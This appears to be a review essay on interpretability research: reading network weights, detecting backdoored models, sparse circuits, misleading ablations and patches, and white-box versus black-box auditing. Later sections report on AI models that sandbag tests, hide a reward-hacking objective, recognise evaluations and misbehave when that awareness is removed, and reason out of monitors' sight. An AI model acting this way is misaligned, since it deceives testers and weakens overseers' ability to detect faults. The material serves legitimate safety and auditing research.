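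- In Whac-A-Mole, moles pop up in nine holes, and the player hits one by standing on it and choosing to do nothing. Astra named the game each time but thought that the player collects a mole by stepping on it. An earlier version of the network had learned to use only six of the holes, and Astra found exactly those six.
- In the second game, an asteroid falls towards a spaceship that shoots at it. Astra described the movement almost perfectly, called the game Frogger in all three runs, and never noticed that the ship fires the shots.
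- In the third, the player can't leave the middle row, and the "up" and "down" actions fire shots. In one run of three, Astra worked out that these actions must do something other than move, and suggested shooting.

I would count only some of these misses against Astra. A network can learn to dodge shots without representing who fires them, so its weights may not contain that information. But the Whac-A-Mole network must do nothing when a mole is underneath, so its weights contain that rule.

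### Familiar names for unfamiliar networks

A language model can also seem to read a network's weights when it is relying on knowledge of common datasets. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters, but no tools or class names.

Opus recognised a network trained on CIFAR-10. The output-layer weights from several hidden units have one sign for outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 and the opposite sign for the other six. In CIFAR-10's standard class order, those four outputs are the vehicles and the other six are the animals.

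Ahmed then rearranged the outputs so that the vehicles were at 2, 4, 5 and 7, which doesn't affect the network's accuracy. Opus found the split in its new place in the weights, but it filled in the class names from memory, assuming the standard order. All nine pairs of classes that it interpreted were wrong. For example, it took the automobile and truck for a deer and a horse.

The same thing happened with a network that classifies satellite pictures with 99.57% accuracy. Opus mistook it for an animal classifier. A dark-green detector raises the network's output for trees, and Opus labelled that output "frog".

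Opus was better at details that require arithmetic. Some layers keep a running variance that starts at 1. Each training step keeps 90% of the old value and adds 10% of a new measurement, so if the measurements are tiny, three steps leave about 0.9³, or 0.729. Opus correctly inferred from such values that one network had stopped training after about three steps.

Ahmed ran most of these tests only once, and perhaps no reader could follow 125,000 weights by hand in a single reply. But the rearranged outputs show why naming a famous dataset is poor evidence that someone has understood the weights.

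### Turning a written network back into code

The results are much better for networks that a language model has written. Goworek and colleagues separately asked Opus 5.5 and Astra to translate Astra's Breakout network into a Python program. Both had the rules of the game and could analyse the weights with code, but were told not to run the network or simulate the game.

Each model finished in a few minutes, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states that the researchers tested. Both models also explained that two units in the first layer detect the ball's direction and four calculate where it will come down, which matched the design Astra had described when it wrote the network. Both could reproduce the network's outputs without being told that it played a game.

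Translating a network seems to be no harder than writing one. GPT-5.6 Sol, whose own Breakout network scored only 14, also translated Astra's network without error. But all the networks in this test were written rather than trained, and trained networks look very different. Astra's network uses only a few weights, with a median size of 10, whereas a trained Breakout network uses nearly all of its weights, with a median size of 0.08.

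### Looking for hidden behaviour

Reading a network's weights would be most valuable for finding behaviour that tests can miss. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a certain trigger, and a tester who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to try it.

Goworek and colleagues trained 190-million-weight language models, some of which learned to write gibberish whenever a particular keyword appeared. They gave Astra the weights of a clean model and a poisoned one as text, without letting it run code, and asked which was poisoned. They also tested Astra on pairs of adapters, one harmless and one malicious, for the small Qwen model it had repaired.

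| What to pick out of a pair | Astra | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Model poisoned throughout training | 10 of 10 | 23 of 28 |
| Model poisoned by later fine-tuning | 7 of 10 | 8 of 21 |
| Adapter that makes the model lie or run a scam | 23 of 32 | 14 of 32 |
| Adapter with a backdoor | 13 and 17 of 32 | No better than chance |

(Astra's two scores in the last row are for different levels of reasoning effort. The Qwen scores leave out runs that reached a length limit.)

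Guessing would get at least 7 out of 10 right about 17% of the time, so the second result is weak evidence. Guessing would get at least 23 out of 32 right only about 1% of the time, but those trials reused the same four adapters, so that result is less certain than it looks.

Astra never found a trigger or worked out what a malicious model did. In the easiest test, it noticed some very rare tokens whose vectors had changed during training in the poisoned model but not in the clean one, and it mistook them for the trigger. The changes probably came from training the model to output gibberish, which used tokens from the whole vocabulary. A backdoor that produced ordinary words would not have left this clue.

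These language models have about 11,000 times as many weights as the game networks, and Astra's descriptions of them were much vaguer. Size may be one reason, but the tasks also differed. A game's layout is visible in the first layer, while a keyword's effect depends on many layers together.

### Training a network to be legible

One can also train a network to be easier to read, rather than look for better ways to read existing ones. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this with small language models that predict Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number they kept, until the sparsest models had only about one nonzero weight in a thousand. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes it harder for the network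 to spread a concept over many neurons.

The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a piece of text. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it when everything else in the network was fixed at its average. The circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predict code equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head finds the opening mark by using the first signal as its key, and copies the type of mark to the end of the text by using the second as its value.

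Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far and checks whether the result is high enough. If the signal is 1 for an open bracket and 0 for anything else, two open brackets among 10 tokens give 0.2, but two among 100 give only 0.02. The model should therefore fail to close the second bracket when a nested list is very long. Gao and colleagues found that it does, and that ordinary models of similar ability fail in the same way.

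A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as an ordinary model of the same ability. If the total size stays the same, making a model sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Larger models improve this trade-off, but keeping them legible beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights is still an unsolved problem. The researchers interpreted three circuits in full, which they had chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day.

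Because sparse models need so much compute, Gao and colleagues don't expect them to match the leading models. They have therefore begun using sparse models to help understand ordinary ones. They train a sparse model together with maps, much like stitching layers, that convert its activations into those of an ordinary model. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and mapped the change to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close double-quoted text with a single quotation mark.

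A small circuit may still give the wrong explanation. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduced the main results and found evidence that the search can produce circuits that were not really present in the original model.

### Why written networks are easier to read

When Astra writes a network, it decides what each unit should do before it sets the weights, and it leaves out every connection that it doesn't need. Gradient descent adjusts the weights only to improve the output, so nothing keeps different jobs in different units. A network also tends to represent more things than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. Suppose three tokens have to share two dimensions:

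```
A = (1, 0)     B = (−0.5, 0.87)     C = (−0.5, −0.87)
```

If a model uses these vectors both to read tokens and to score them, each token raises its own logit by 1 and lowers the other two by 0.5. The model may need only the increase. The decreases occur because the space has too few dimensions for three vectors at right angles, but someone reading the weights could easily mistake them for a rule that B should not follow A.

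In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found such accidental connections in a one-layer model with 4,096 tokens and 256 dimensions. They multiplied its matrices together, as Elhage and colleagues had done, and described the MLP by 4,096 features that are easier to interpret than its neurons. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This does little harm to the model's predictions because other connections usually outweigh it.

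Measuring the effect of connections on real text identifies many of the unimportant ones. Removing the 70% with the least effect raised the model's prediction error by only 0.01. But multiplying out the matrices had turned 2.9 million weights into 331 million connections, so about 100 million were still left to interpret. Turner, Wu and Batson suspect that describing the model with different features would help more than a better filter. Ordinary neurons may also be more useful than people thought. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons allow descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders.

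A deliberately designed network can still be hard to read. Every weight in the Jane Street network had a purpose, but the network computes MD5, which is a long calculation, and Alex needed many days to identify it and had to run the network to do so. Astra's Breakout network is legible partly because its strategy takes only a few lines of code. A trained network can be legible where its weights connect directly to something with a known meaning, such as a cell of the game grid or a token in the vocabulary. The layers in between have no such labels, and Opus mostly skipped them in Ahmed's tests.

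## Does a successful intervention show that the network is understood?

Researchers often change X in a network, see behaviour Y change, and conclude that X produces Y. The change to X did cause the change in Y, but it doesn't follow that X produces Y in the unmodified network. For example, rescaling Qwen's final normalisation stopped many of its loops, but that is no reason to think the loops start there.

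Controlling a network means changing its behaviour in a chosen way, and trial and error can be enough for that. Predicting it means knowing in advance what it will do with a new input or after a new change. Explaining it means describing the steps from input to output in a form that a person can follow. Running an exact copy of a network predicts its outputs perfectly without explaining them. Even a complete explanation may give little control. Alex knew that the Jane Street network computed MD5, but still had to try one combination of words after another to find the input that produced an output of 1.

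*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) defines understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. By this definition, an edit found by testing hundreds of candidates is not evidence of understanding, even if it works well.

### A chip that engineers already understood

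In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested the methods of neuroscience on a system whose workings are fully known, the MOS 6502 processor. The Apple I used this processor, and an early Atari games console used a nearly identical version. An exact simulation gave them the state of all 3,510 transistors and every wire. They studied three behaviours of the processor: starting up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

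"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" reports an experiment that removed each transistor in turn from a simulated chip running three video games. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Each of the other 385 was needed by some games but not by others. A transistor that only Donkey Kong needs does some small job, such as part of an addition, that Donkey Kong happens to depend on and the other two games do not. The usual inference from such a result, that the transistor is specifically for Donkey Kong, would therefore be wrong.

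Recording the chip's activity didn't help much either. Some transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although none of the paper's five examples is directly connected with brightness. A statistical breakdown of all the activity found patterns that matched the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory. These signals are real, but identifying them falls far short of the account engineering students learn, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and sends numbers to an arithmetic unit made of adders, which are made of logic gates.

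A lack of access can't explain the result on the simulated chip, which was as open to exact, repeatable changes as a neural network is. This matters because one reply to the result is that people who study neural networks have much better tools than neuroscientists. Sharkey and colleagues point out that AI systems allow access and control that are impossible with biological ones. Every run is repeatable, and one can overwrite a single activation without disturbing anything else.

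A better version of the reply is that network researchers have more control over the inputs. Starting up a game uses many parts of the chip at once, and Jonas and Kording think that removing transistors might have taught them more if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. Network researchers can come close to this by using two sentences that differ only in the order of two names. This advantage applies only to behaviours that someone knows how to isolate.

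### When other parts make up for the loss

Removing a component may barely change an output even when the component contributes to it. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared two measures of a layer's importance in a 7-billion-parameter language model completing factual statements: the layer's direct contribution to the logit of the model's top answer, and how far that logit fell when they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts. For most layers and prompts, the fall was smaller than the direct contribution. It should have been at least as large, because later layers also lost an input they may have needed.

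In their examples, a later attention layer contributed more to the answer after they disabled an earlier one. Late MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. Some networks learn to cope with missing parts because training randomly switches parts off, but this one was not trained that way.

Backup parts are easy to miss when one removes components one at a time. GPT-2 small has eight known backup heads that help complete sentences like the one about Mary and John. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks the model's heads by importance in two ways. Ranking them by the damage from removing each head alone places a backup head above a randomly chosen other head only 60% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Ranking them by how much importance each head gains after the three main heads are removed does so 94% of the time.

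Some of the compensation needs no backup at all, because normalisation rescales whatever is left. Suppose that the stream is (4, 3), that its first coordinate supports the answer, and that one head supplied 1.75 of the 4:

| Stream | Length | Support for the answer after normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 5 | 0.80 |
| (2.25, 3), still divided by 5 | – | 0.45 |
| (2.25, 3), divided by its own length | 3.75 | 0.60 |

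The head's direct contribution is 0.35, but removing it causes a drop of only 0.20. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) estimates that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though the amount is noisy. The share also depends on which components are removed. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads from GPT-2 XL, and other heads and MLPs supplied 0.51 of the 0.97 logits that the model recovered.

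Words such as "backup" and "repair" suggest that the network detects damage and responds. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, give a simpler account. They varied the strength λ of the signal from a main component, with 1 for normal, 0 for no signal and −1 for the opposite signal. They then measured how much a later component contributed to the right answer:

```
contribution = own + γ·λ
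```

If own is 1 and γ is −3, the later component's contribution is −2 in a normal run and 1 when the signal is removed. The contribution rises because there is no longer a signal to oppose, while γ stays the same. Someone who sees only the two contributions may wrongly think that the component has started compensating for the missing signal.

Ahmad and colleagues tested this on true-or-false judgements in four language models. Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably to the signal, and 52 of those had a negative γ. The researchers had chosen components that promote or suppress words about truth, so these proportions may not hold elsewhere.

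### A patch through an unused path

An intervention can also change the output by a route that the network never normally takes. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that simply returns its input:

```
hidden values = (x, 0, x)
output = 0·h1 + 2·h2 + 1·h3
```

Only the third value carries the signal. The first has no effect on the output, and the second is always zero. Now run the network on 1 and copy in activations from a run on 5. One can copy whole values, or only the part of the activations that lies along some direction:

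| What one copies | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The third value | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The first two values | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The part along (1, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| The part along (1, −1, 0) | (3, −2, 1) | −3 |

Copying the first two values leaves the output unchanged, as it should. Copying only the part along (1, 1, 0) changes the output to 5, as if that direction stored the input. This partial copy turns a difference in the first value, which does not affect the output, into a change in the second, which is normally inactive.

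A method that searches for effective directions can easily find such a path. Distributed alignment search uses gradient descent to find a direction along which patching has a desired effect. Makelov and colleagues applied it to GPT-2 small and sentences with two names, with the aim of making the model prefer the wrong name. They measured how much of the preference for the right name each patch removed. These are the results for one MLP that earlier work had found to contribute little:

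| What they patched | Preference removed |
|---|---|
| All of the MLP's neurons | −8% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% |
| Only the part of it that the MLP's output matrix can read | 13.5% |
| Only the part that the output matrix ignores | 0% |

Patching all the neurons slightly strengthened the preference for the right answer, while patching only the learned direction removed nearly half of it. As in the small network, most of the direction's effect required both of its parts together. But removing the part with no direct influence barely reduced the effect of a direction learned in the residual stream, so the search doesn't always give misleading results.

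They also show that a rank-one weight edit can do the same thing as such a patch. This may be why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers that did not appear to store them.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed the search method, object to the word "illusion". They regard these effects as ordinary facts about how a network's activations vary. They also argue that the check in the third row of the table rejects good directions. They apply it to the small network's third hidden value, which everyone agrees is the real path, and calculate that the output rises from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5.

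That calculation uses a direction with a length of less than 1, but the patching formula requires a length of exactly 1. With the right length, the hidden values become (1, 1.6, 1.8), the output is 5, and the real path passes the check. The false path (1, 1, 0) also passes, because a single output can depend on only one direction, so the small network can't be used to judge the check. GPT-2's outputs can depend on up to 768 directions, so the check can distinguish more there.

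Wu and colleagues also doubt the evidence from GPT-2, because patching along the learned direction made the wrong name more likely than the right one in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a task, so a component still matters if patching it removes half of the preference for the right name.

As a simple control, *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compares every learned patch with a patch of the whole state at the same place, which involves no learning. For small changes, the effects of directions at right angles add up to the effect of the whole. In the small network they add up exactly. The directions (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0) change the output by +4 and −4, and copying both values changes it by 0. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an effect of the opposite sign. In GPT-2's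 MLP, the rest would have to contribute about −55%.

On the CausalGym benchmark, learned directions typically score two to three times as high as the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz removed most of this excess, both just before the output and inside the network, by training the direction to match the network's own effect instead of rewarding larger effects. A larger effect is therefore not better evidence that the direction is right.

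### Several explanations for one network

Suppose that an explanation passes every test its authors set. Another explanation may pass them too. XOR, for example, has more than one recipe:

```
(A or B) and not (A and B)
(A and not B) or (B and not A)
```

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR. They searched it exhaustively and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. Each circuit had 536 interpretations on average. An interpretation assigns every unit a logic gate that agrees with all of that unit's activations.

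They also started from two recipes and looked for activations in the network that matched their intermediate steps. A match was perfect if changing a step in the recipe always had the same effect on the output as changing the matching activations. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each recipe. As the hidden layers grew from two to five units, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000.

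The small task probably inflates these numbers. Two inputs have only four combinations, which leaves many ways to interpret a unit, and networks that learned several functions at once had fewer explanations. A circuit that works alone also may not be the one the full network relies on. But these are reasons for stricter tests, since researchers use the same criteria on large models, where they can't list the alternatives.

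Having several explanations isn't always a problem. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that an explanation depends on the chosen level of detail, so one circuit can have many explanations. The two XOR recipes, however, have different intermediate steps at the same level of detail. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could accept any explanation that allows prediction and control, and stop looking for a unique one.

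Matching an algorithm to a network becomes meaningless if the matching is too flexible. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) study maps that translate a network's activations into an algorithm's variables and back. They prove that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm matches any network that solves the task, under a few further assumptions, mainly that every layer keeps all the information about the input. Roughly, the map can then recover the input, run the algorithm itself and produce activations that lead to the required output.

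In practice too, language models with random weights matched an algorithm for the two-name task in 100% of tests when the map was powerful, although they can't do the task. Far-apart stitches succeeded for a similar reason, as the translating part could produce activations that worked. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in a fully trained model. But requiring linear maps assumes that networks store variables along straight directions, and the curved paths for weekdays and months suggest that some variables are stored differently.

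### What random changes can achieve

If good edits are rare, finding one suggests that the editor knew where to look. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, measured how rare they are by adding a little random noise to every weight of a pretrained model and testing the result. They define the density of good edits as:

```
density(m) = probability that a random change raises the score by at least m
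```

In Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the share of random changes that helped with a task rose steadily with model size, and on some tasks most changes helped. Those that helped most with one task often did worse on others. Gan and Isola describe large pretrained models as surrounded by a thicket of task experts, while untrained and very small models have hardly any nearby.

They turned this into a method that tests up to 5,000 random changes to a model on examples of a task, keeps the best 50, and combines the changed models' answers by vote. It mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning, though the models trained with reinforcement learning gave only one answer to each problem. On GSM8K, the method raised a 3-billion-parameter model's score to 86.7%. Of that score, 19.0 points came from fixing the format of answers that were already correct, and 12.3 came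 from solving problems the original model had got wrong.

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains but doubt that they come from experts hidden among the weights. They left the weights alone and gave each of the 50 voters its own random preferences among tokens, by adding a fixed random number to every token's logit. These are some of their results for a 7-billion-parameter model, in per cent:

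| Task | Original | Random weight changes | Random token preferences | Voting on ordinary samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (number puzzles) | 66.6 | 91.7 | 90.7 | 92.1 |
| MATH-500 | 63.3 | 80.7 | 81.3 | 77.7 |
| MBPP (programming) | 64.3 | 76.1 | 73.2 | 74.4 |
| USPTO (chemistry) | 28.6 | 42.6 | 42.7 | 36.3 |

Most of the gain therefore seems to come from producing varied answers, selecting good voters and combining their votes. On USPTO, the random preferences also raised the score by making the model choose the most common class more often, which doesn't make it better at chemistry. Dufour and colleagues accept that useful structure may still exist near the pretrained weights.

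They also added noise to one block at a time, and this produced a substantial gain on Countdown for every block. Changing a single part of the first block, such as the matrix that produces the values for attention, recovered at least 85% of the full gain. Someone who had tried only one of these parts could have concluded that the model solves number puzzles there.

When someone finds an edit by trial and error, the number of attempts matters as much as the result, as it did in the search for layer orders. A fair comparison gives random edits of the same size and kind as many attempts as the method had, then tests the best edits from both on new problems.

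### Evidence that would count

The most convincing evidence that a network is understood is a correct prediction about an intervention that nobody has tried. Ahmad and colleagues fitted their lines at signal strengths of 1, 0 and −1, then measured the components at ½ and −½. The median error was within 9% of a component's range. They acknowledge that this is a fairly easy test, since many smooth curves would pass close to the same points. They also used the weights to estimate how strongly each component would respond, and the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the measured strengths. This result is more impressive because the estimates used no experimental data.

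A control tests the method where there is nothing to find, such as on a random direction, a network with random weights, or the same network with its labels rearranged. Rearranging the labels revealed that Opus had filled in class names from memory. If the method does equally well on the control, its success on the real network means little.

An explanation should also predict what an edit will not change. Checking this requires tests that were not used to choose the edit, preferably on tasks where the explanation predicts no change.

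Finally, one can test the method on a network whose mechanism is already known, as Jonas and Kording recommend. Tracr produces such networks by compiling them from programs. Failure here is a serious warning, but success doesn't guarantee that the method works on trained networks, which are much less tidy.

Astra's repair of Qwen passes some of these tests. It did far better than a random direction, and Astra's failure with Gemma, which rarely loops, fits the idea that the edit works by stopping loops. But Astra found the strength of the edit by search instead of predicting it, and nobody gave random edits the same number of attempts. Scores for maths and for following instructions both rose, but looping can lower both, so they are poor tests for side effects. Claude's very different edit also worked, so the repair is good evidence that Qwen's looping can be controlled, but weak evidence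 about why it happens.

Gao and colleagues' circuit for closing brackets does better, because they used it to correctly predict that the model would fail on long nested lists. Still, any circuit that averages its signal over the text would fail on the same lists, so the result is better evidence that the model averages than that it uses the particular neurons they identified. This distinction matters because Drori found evidence that the search can produce circuits absent from the original model. Useful controls would be to run the same search on a sparse model with random weights and on a compiled network that closes brackets by a known method.

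## When does white-box access do better than black-box use?

White-box work can be useful even if it doesn't explain a network, because an auditor may only need to find a fault and an engineer may only need to remove it. But the work is slow and requires access that most people lack, so it makes sense only where it does better than asking the model questions or writing a better prompt.

Researchers disagree on whether fine-tuning counts as white-box access. Casper and colleagues say it does, but they mention that OpenAI has let customers fine-tune a model without giving them its weights. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025) lists it among the black-box methods. It is therefore clearer to compare three options: using a model as it is, fine-tuning it, and working directly on its activations or weights.

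### The case for looking inside

Casper and colleagues set out the first full case for white-box audits in 2024. Black-box testers can try only a tiny share of all possible inputs and have to guess which ones matter, so they can show that a fault exists but not that it is absent. A developer who knows the tests can also train a model to pass them without removing the flaw. Asking a language model to explain its answer doesn't solve this, because the explanation often doesn't match how the model reached the answer.

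Access to gradients makes it much easier to find inputs that cause failures. A gradient shows which small change to the input brings the model closer to failing, whereas a black-box attacker has to estimate this from many queries. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers found some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using gradients to attack models with public weights, then trying the same text on the closed models. An auditor with white-box access can also alter the activations directly, which may reveal a backdoor even if nobody can guess the prompt that triggers it.

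Test conversations can show that a model adjusts its answers to the user's politics, a form of sycophancy, but they can't rule it out. Casper and colleagues suggest that an auditor train a classifier to tell from the model's activations whether the user is conservative or liberal. If no classifier can, the model is unlikely to be adjusting its answers. In practice this test will rarely clear a model, because when users mention their politics, the activations almost certainly carry that information, whether or not the model uses it. A classifier can also fail because it is too simple, even when the activations carry the information.

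*Reading Made-Up Minds*, a personal essay, bases its case on exact comparisons. A model can be rerun on the same case with only the defendant's name changed, which is impossible with a human judge. This is a good reason to study models, but it requires only black-box access, because anyone who can send prompts can change a name. White-box access also lets researchers keep the prompt the same and change a single internal signal.

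The most influential argument for white-box access concerns deception. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that a model's outputs are unreliable evidence of whether it deceives people, because a deceptive model may also deceive its testers. He compared relying on outputs to finding terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists. He proposed an "MRI for AI", a scan of a model's internals that would reveal most of its problems, and bet that it would exist within five to ten years. Anthropic aims to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

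Newer models have strengthened the case for white-box access. Developers often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers, which works only if the important steps are in the text. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

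### The case against

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that more than a decade of trying to reverse-engineer networks has produced almost nothing of use. One early method highlighted the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most to a classifier, but the highlights barely changed when researchers randomized some of the network's layers. In another study, a neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to a clear pattern, but the pattern vanished when the researchers used a different set of sentences. Google DeepMind made sparse autoencoders a lower priority in March 2025, after the autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests.

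They also doubt that such explanations are possible. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can follow is perhaps a paragraph long. Anything that short must leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. This is a strong argument against a short explanation of a whole model, but the mechanism behind one behaviour can be much simpler. In OpenAI's sparse model, for example, a circuit with nine connections closes quotation marks.

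Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend finding and changing patterns that extend over many neurons, as steering vectors do, instead of tracing individual parts. This also requires white-box access, so they object only to one way of using it.

Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, once believed that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, but now thinks that people who argue this hold black-box methods to a standard that interpretability can't meet either. Every current interpretability tool leaves part of a model's activations unexplained, so finding no sign of deception doesn't prove that there is none. Besides asking simple questions, black-box testers can set traps, question many copies of a model separately and compare their answers, or edit a model's written reasoning so that it appears to have concluded that nobody is testing it.

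Nanda therefore recommends combining methods that fail in different ways. Suppose two checks each miss 20% of hidden faults. If they fail independently, together they miss only 4%, but if they miss the same faults, together they still miss 20%. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda singles out probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations, as a boring technique that works.

Goedecke's objection is more practical and applies to editing weights. Goedecke compares a language model that can edit weights to one that can alter a compiled program, the machine code that a computer runs. That ability is impressive, but programmers still do better to change the source code and compile it again. The equivalent for a network is training, so Goedecke expects language models to speed up AI research by improving training, not by changing weights directly.

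*Reading Made-Up Minds* uses the same comparison to defend direct edits. Engineers patch a compiled program when they don't have its source code, and a trained network never had any. But anyone who has a network's weights can train it further on new examples, while a program can't be recompiled without its source, and this difference favours Goedecke.

Most users of the leading models cannot see the weights, so they can benefit from white-box methods only if someone else applies them. Casper and colleagues suggest ways to give outside auditors white-box access without leaking the weights. Auditors could run their programs remotely on the developer's servers, or work in a secure room on the developer's premises, as international inspectors do at nuclear facilities. They could also have legal duties of confidentiality like those of financial auditors. Remote access is hard to design because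 some apparently harmless results would let an auditor reconstruct the weights. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that every audit should have at least black-box access, which carries less risk, and asks when auditors need more.

### Changing behaviour

Prompting has usually done best when the aim is to change what a model writes. The main evidence comes from Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, who tried to make two Gemma 2 models bring a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into their answers to unrelated requests. They used 500 concepts for each of two layers in each model, with 144 training examples per concept. A language model graded every answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the request and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades:

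```
score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/request + 1/fluency)
```

Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5. If any grade is 0, the overall score is 0, so a method gets no credit for mentioning the bridge in an answer that makes no sense.

For prompting, another language model wrote an instruction to put before each request. For the steering methods, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each concept, picked the best on half of the requests and tested it on the other half. These are the averages over both layers:

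| Method | Steering, 2B model | Steering, 9B model | Detection, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT (trained change to activations) | 0.71 | 0.77 | not tested |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.64 | 0.59 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 (trained direction) | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.938 |
| Difference of averages | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.695 |

On the smaller model, the best trained change to the activations worked as well as prompting. On the larger model, prompting worked much better, presumably because that model follows instructions better. Leading models follow instructions better still, so the gap may be wider for them. Ordinary steering vectors, computed as the difference between average activations, did badly on both models.

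The last column covers a different task, deciding whether a text contains the concept. It gives the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it. Reading the activations did slightly better than asking another language model to judge the text. But simply counting words reached 0.914, so most of the texts must have been easy to classify.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, reply that the test was unfair to sparse autoencoders. When they used labelled examples to choose and name the features, steering came close to the LoRA result. That is a large improvement, but LoRA itself was well behind prompting in Wu and colleagues' experiments. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, also found that the output of a single neuron, chosen without any training, steers a model about as well as trained methods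 do.

Prompting also has the fewest requirements, since it needs no training examples and works on closed models. It is less suitable when the instruction itself would spoil the result. For example, a tester who wants to know how a model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test can't just tell it that it isn't being tested, because that would raise the possibility of a test. Anthropic faced this problem in 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour in the company's usual tests, partly because it often recognised them as tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time.

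### Finding a hidden cause

The results are more mixed when someone has to discover what is wrong with a model. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated it without knowing what they were looking for. Three found the hidden objective, and Amodei writes that some of them made good use of interpretability tools. The team that failed could only query the model, while the others also had its weights and training data. This suggests that fuller access helps, but only one team failed, and the training data may have helped the others more than the weights did.

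The UK AI Security Institute ran a harder game, in which some of the models had nothing wrong with them (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). One team prepared five models, and another had to find those that were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests of ability. The two sandbagging models did better when the input contained a secret password, which proved that they had the ability. The first team had trained them to imitate a weaker model so that their mistakes would look natural. It also gave some models odd but harmless habits to mislead the second team.

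The investigators first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes for deception. They then had 80 more hours, in which they could also fine-tune the models. These are their estimates of the probability that each model was sandbagging:

| Model | What it really was | Without fine-tuning | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on most tests | 25% | 96% |
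| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Normal, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Normal, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Normal small model, padded with layers that do nothing | 95% | 95% |

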